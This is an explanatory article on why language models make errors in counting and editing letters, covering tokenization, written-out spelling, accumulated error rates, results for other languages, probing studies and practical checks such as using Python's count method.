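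Larni and colleagues attribute many errors on string length to the tokenizer. When models answered immediately, with no examples, they gave the right length for 98% of single-token English words but only 46% of those with six or more tokens. Words with more tokens are also longer, though, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of token count from that of length. They also found that random strings were easier than English words with the same number of tokens, but the random strings were shorter. Random strings averaged 1.9 characters per token and English words 3.2, so a six-token string would have about 11 characters if random and about 19 if an English word. Comparing strings of equal length gives better evidence. Qwen3.5-27B, answering immediately after four examples, was right for every random string but only 91.5% of English words, which suggests that longer tokens make the task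 harder.

### Why writing the letters out helps

When a model writes "s t r a w b e r r y" before counting the r's, each letter becomes a separate token. Attention heads can then read the letters directly, so the model no longer has to infer how many r's "str" and "berry" contain while adding them up.

Counting separate tokens suits attention well. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, describe a theory in which a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and returns the share that meet some condition. For the ten letters of "strawberry", the share of r's would be:

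3 ÷ 10 = 0.3

A model that has worked out what share of a word's letters match a given letter still needs the total number of letters to get a count. In experiments, small transformers learned to tell which of two symbols was more common, even in strings longer than those in training. But they could not learn to tell whether a count was odd or even, which depends on every symbol. Giving a model each symbol separately therefore doesn't guarantee an exact count.

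Writing also gives the model more computation. A model that answers at once has only a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and each token it writes before answering adds another pass. It can keep a running total by writing a number next to each letter. Altabaa and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer can in principle carry out any computation if it can write enough intermediate steps.

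All of this relies on correct spelling, and small error rates add up over a long string, as they did for the models that Cosma and colleagues trained to reverse strings. At 99% per letter, a ten-letter word comes out right 0.99^10 = 90% of the time. The last column below uses the average length of an English document in the SyntaxBench task on character positions:

| Accuracy per letter | 10 letters | 30 letters | 2,128 characters |
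|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | almost never |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 12% |

These figures depend on errors being independent, which is only roughly true. A model that has learned a word's spelling well will probably get all of its letters right, so errors are more likely to cluster in rare words and unfamiliar names.

Long texts can also require more reasoning tokens than a model is allowed. Larni and colleagues set a limit of 8,192. If a model needs four tokens to write each character with its number and punctuation, an average document of 2,128 characters would take 8,512 tokens. The limit could therefore explain some of the failures on that task, although a model could use fewer tokens by adding up the lengths of whole words.

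### How written-out counting fails

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model with about 1.5 billion parameters how many r's are in "strawberry", and they reproduce its reasoning trace in *From Outcome to Representation*. The model first spelled the word "s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r". The trace includes eight, nine and ten as possible lengths for the word. After several attempts, the model spelled the word correctly and numbered every letter, with an R at positions 3, 8 and 9. It then counted only the R's at positions 3 and 8 and answered 2.

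The model answered wrongly because it misread its own list. The misspelling at the start didn't cause the error, since the model had corrected it before reading the list. A 3-billion-parameter model in *REL* (2024) made a similar mistake. It spelled "strawberry" correctly, picked out "R-R-Y" as the R's and answered 2.

In a trace from *The First Impression Problem* (2025), the model left out an R when it spelled "S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-Y", which has only two R's, yet it gave the correct answer of 3. In another passage, the model repeatedly questioned a correct count because it recalled the word as having two R's. A model's first guess can evidently affect its reasoning even when it conflicts with the written letters, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the written steps led to it.

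These are single examples, two of them from small models, so they don't show how often such errors occur. They suggest checking separately whether the model copied the letters correctly and whether it counted them correctly.

### Whether poor counting predicts other failures

Datta and colleagues write that language models' poor letter counting "raises doubts" about their spelling correction, transliteration and reasoning over structured text. The researchers tested none of these three tasks, and the evidence differs from task to task.

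To correct a misspelling, a model has to identify the intended word and write its usual tokens, which requires no counting. The models that Tsuji and colleagues tested usually coped with a typo in a definition even when they answered immediately, perhaps with help from the other words. But Edman and colleagues cite one study in which language models did poorly at spelling correction in Kazakh, and others in which models trained specifically for the task did better than language models in Chinese and Arabic. This work dates from 2023 and 2024, and the poor results in Kazakh could reflect how little Kazakh text the models were trained on.

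Language models' tendency to write real words probably helps them correct ordinary spelling mistakes. It could also make them wrongly change an intentional unusual spelling, as in a surname or variable name.

Transliteration depends on sounds and on the conventions of two scripts, so a model's accuracy at counting letters is weak evidence of how well it transliterates. Direct evidence is scarce. The closest results in EXECUTE concern Korean, where each written syllable is a block of two or more letters. The best model split a block into its letters correctly 66% of the time. Models were usually right about whether a block contained a given letter, with a best score of 97%. So they seem to have some information about the parts of a syllable without being able to list them reliably, which could cause errors in transliteration too.

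Reliability on structured text depends largely on how the structure is marked. SyntaxBench required every answer in JSON, a data format that uses braces and quotation marks. Across the five models that reasoned in writing, at most 3.6% of answers were invalid when the prompt included four examples. Each answer had only one field, so this was an easy test, but it shows that models can follow a format exactly while failing at edit distance. Braces and quotation marks reach the model as tokens or parts of tokens, and they are common in training text. A file that marks its fields by character position, such as one with fixed-width columns, is closer to the task on which GPT-OSS-20B scored 6.8%.

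A model can copy text exactly without knowing its letters, because it only has to repeat the same tokens. To name the longest string in a list, a model has to choose the right one and then copy it exactly. With reasoning, four of the five models did this for 98% to 100% of the lists of random strings. The fifth, Nemotron-Cascade-2, did it for 72%, and its errors could have come from either step. All of these strings were about as long as English words, so the scores don't show how well models copy a long key or a whole page.

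Neither CharBench nor SyntaxBench tests identifiers in code. A model only has to copy an existing name to reuse it, so the results for random strings are a reasonable guide. Changing one letter inside a long name is more like the insertion and swapping tasks that Llama 3.3 failed.

A model's accuracy at counting letters does not reliably predict its accuracy even on other character tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly counted a letter's occurrences in 79% of CharBench questions but found the letter's last position in only 21%. Rabe and colleagues' spelling embeddings likewise helped with counting but not with reversing words.

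Near-perfect letter editing does not guarantee equal gains on other tasks. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared models that read bytes with otherwise similar ones that read subword tokens in *Byte Language Models*. With 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.9% on CUTE and the subword model 80.8%, presumably both without written reasoning. On questions about text in photographs, they scored 55.4% and 50.8% respectively. Some of that smaller gain may come from extra computation, since byte models process several times as many tokens for the same text.

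### Languages other than English

Results for English don't carry over directly to other languages. These are the best average scores in EXECUTE, again for models that answered directly after four examples:

| Language | Characters per token | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.05 | 77% |
| Russian | 2.14 | 71% |
| Arabic | 1.90 | 69% |
| Hindi | 1.31 | 86% |
| Korean | 1.25 | 81% |
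| Chinese | 1.20 | 84% |
| Amharic | 0.48 | 96% |

The averages include the tasks on whole words, which partly explains why English, with its mostly single-token words, does better than Russian and Arabic.

Amharic has the highest score even though the models had seen the least text in it. Edman and colleagues found almost equally high scores for Tamazight and Santali, two languages the models had probably hardly seen. They expect scores in Amharic to fall as models learn more of the language. High accuracy at editing letters is therefore not evidence that a model understands a language, and it may even be easier to achieve when the model doesn't.

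### What the internal findings add

The studies of model internals help predict which tasks a model is likely to do well. Reading misspelled words and breaking lines help a model predict ordinary text, but counting letters rarely does, so users can't assume that a model will count reliably just because counting seems simple to a person.

Probing results from Acharya and colleagues help to explain why the form of a prompt matters so much. Their probe could not read a word's length from the word's own tokens any better than from the set of letters in it. At the answer position, after a question about length and three worked examples, the probe beat that baseline by 38 points. The model apparently assembles the length only when an answer requires it, so a prompt that doesn't clearly lead up to an answer may fail to trigger the process. Garcia's experiments on counting words showed that an instruction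 to answer at once can matter just as much. A score is hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the prompt, the number of examples, the token limit and whether the model reasoned in writing.

One correct answer is very weak evidence of a general ability, because the model may give the same answer for every word. The strawberry question is even weaker evidence because it is famous. Rabe and colleagues report that in November 2025 leading models answered it correctly when asked directly but made mistakes on slight variations, which suggests that they had learned the answer to that question.

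Small changes inside a model can also alter its answer. When Li and colleagues increased the activity of a single neuron by 10%, the model's count of the r's in "strawberry" changed from two to three, after briefly reaching six.

### Checks for exact work

A useful test of letter counting needs many words, chosen so that each correct answer occurs equally often. The words should also be matched for length and number of repeated letters, as the probing studies showed. Adding random strings shows whether the model depends on familiar words. The model's score should be compared with the score for always giving the same answer.

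If a model has to work without tools, it helps to ask for one numbered letter per line. A person or a program can join the letters and compare them with the original word, which catches spelling errors before they affect the count. The total needs a separate check, since models sometimes misread a correct list. A second model may catch some of the remaining errors. Uzan and Pinter found almost no overlap between the words that different models miscounted, but much more overlap in errors when the models had to find a letter's last position.

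Running code is safer for exact operations. Uzan and Pinter suggest it, as do Larni and colleagues. In Python, "strawberry".count("r") returns 3 every time. Neither study measured how often models with a code tool get the right answer, and the tool doesn't remove every source of error. A model might not use it, or might miscopy a long string into the program. A program that reads the text directly from the original file or message avoids the copying error.

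The program also has to count the right thing. `"Mississippi".count("m")` returns 0 because the method is case-sensitive. Edman and colleagues treated a Hindi letter and its vowel sign as one character, but Python's `len()` counts them as two.
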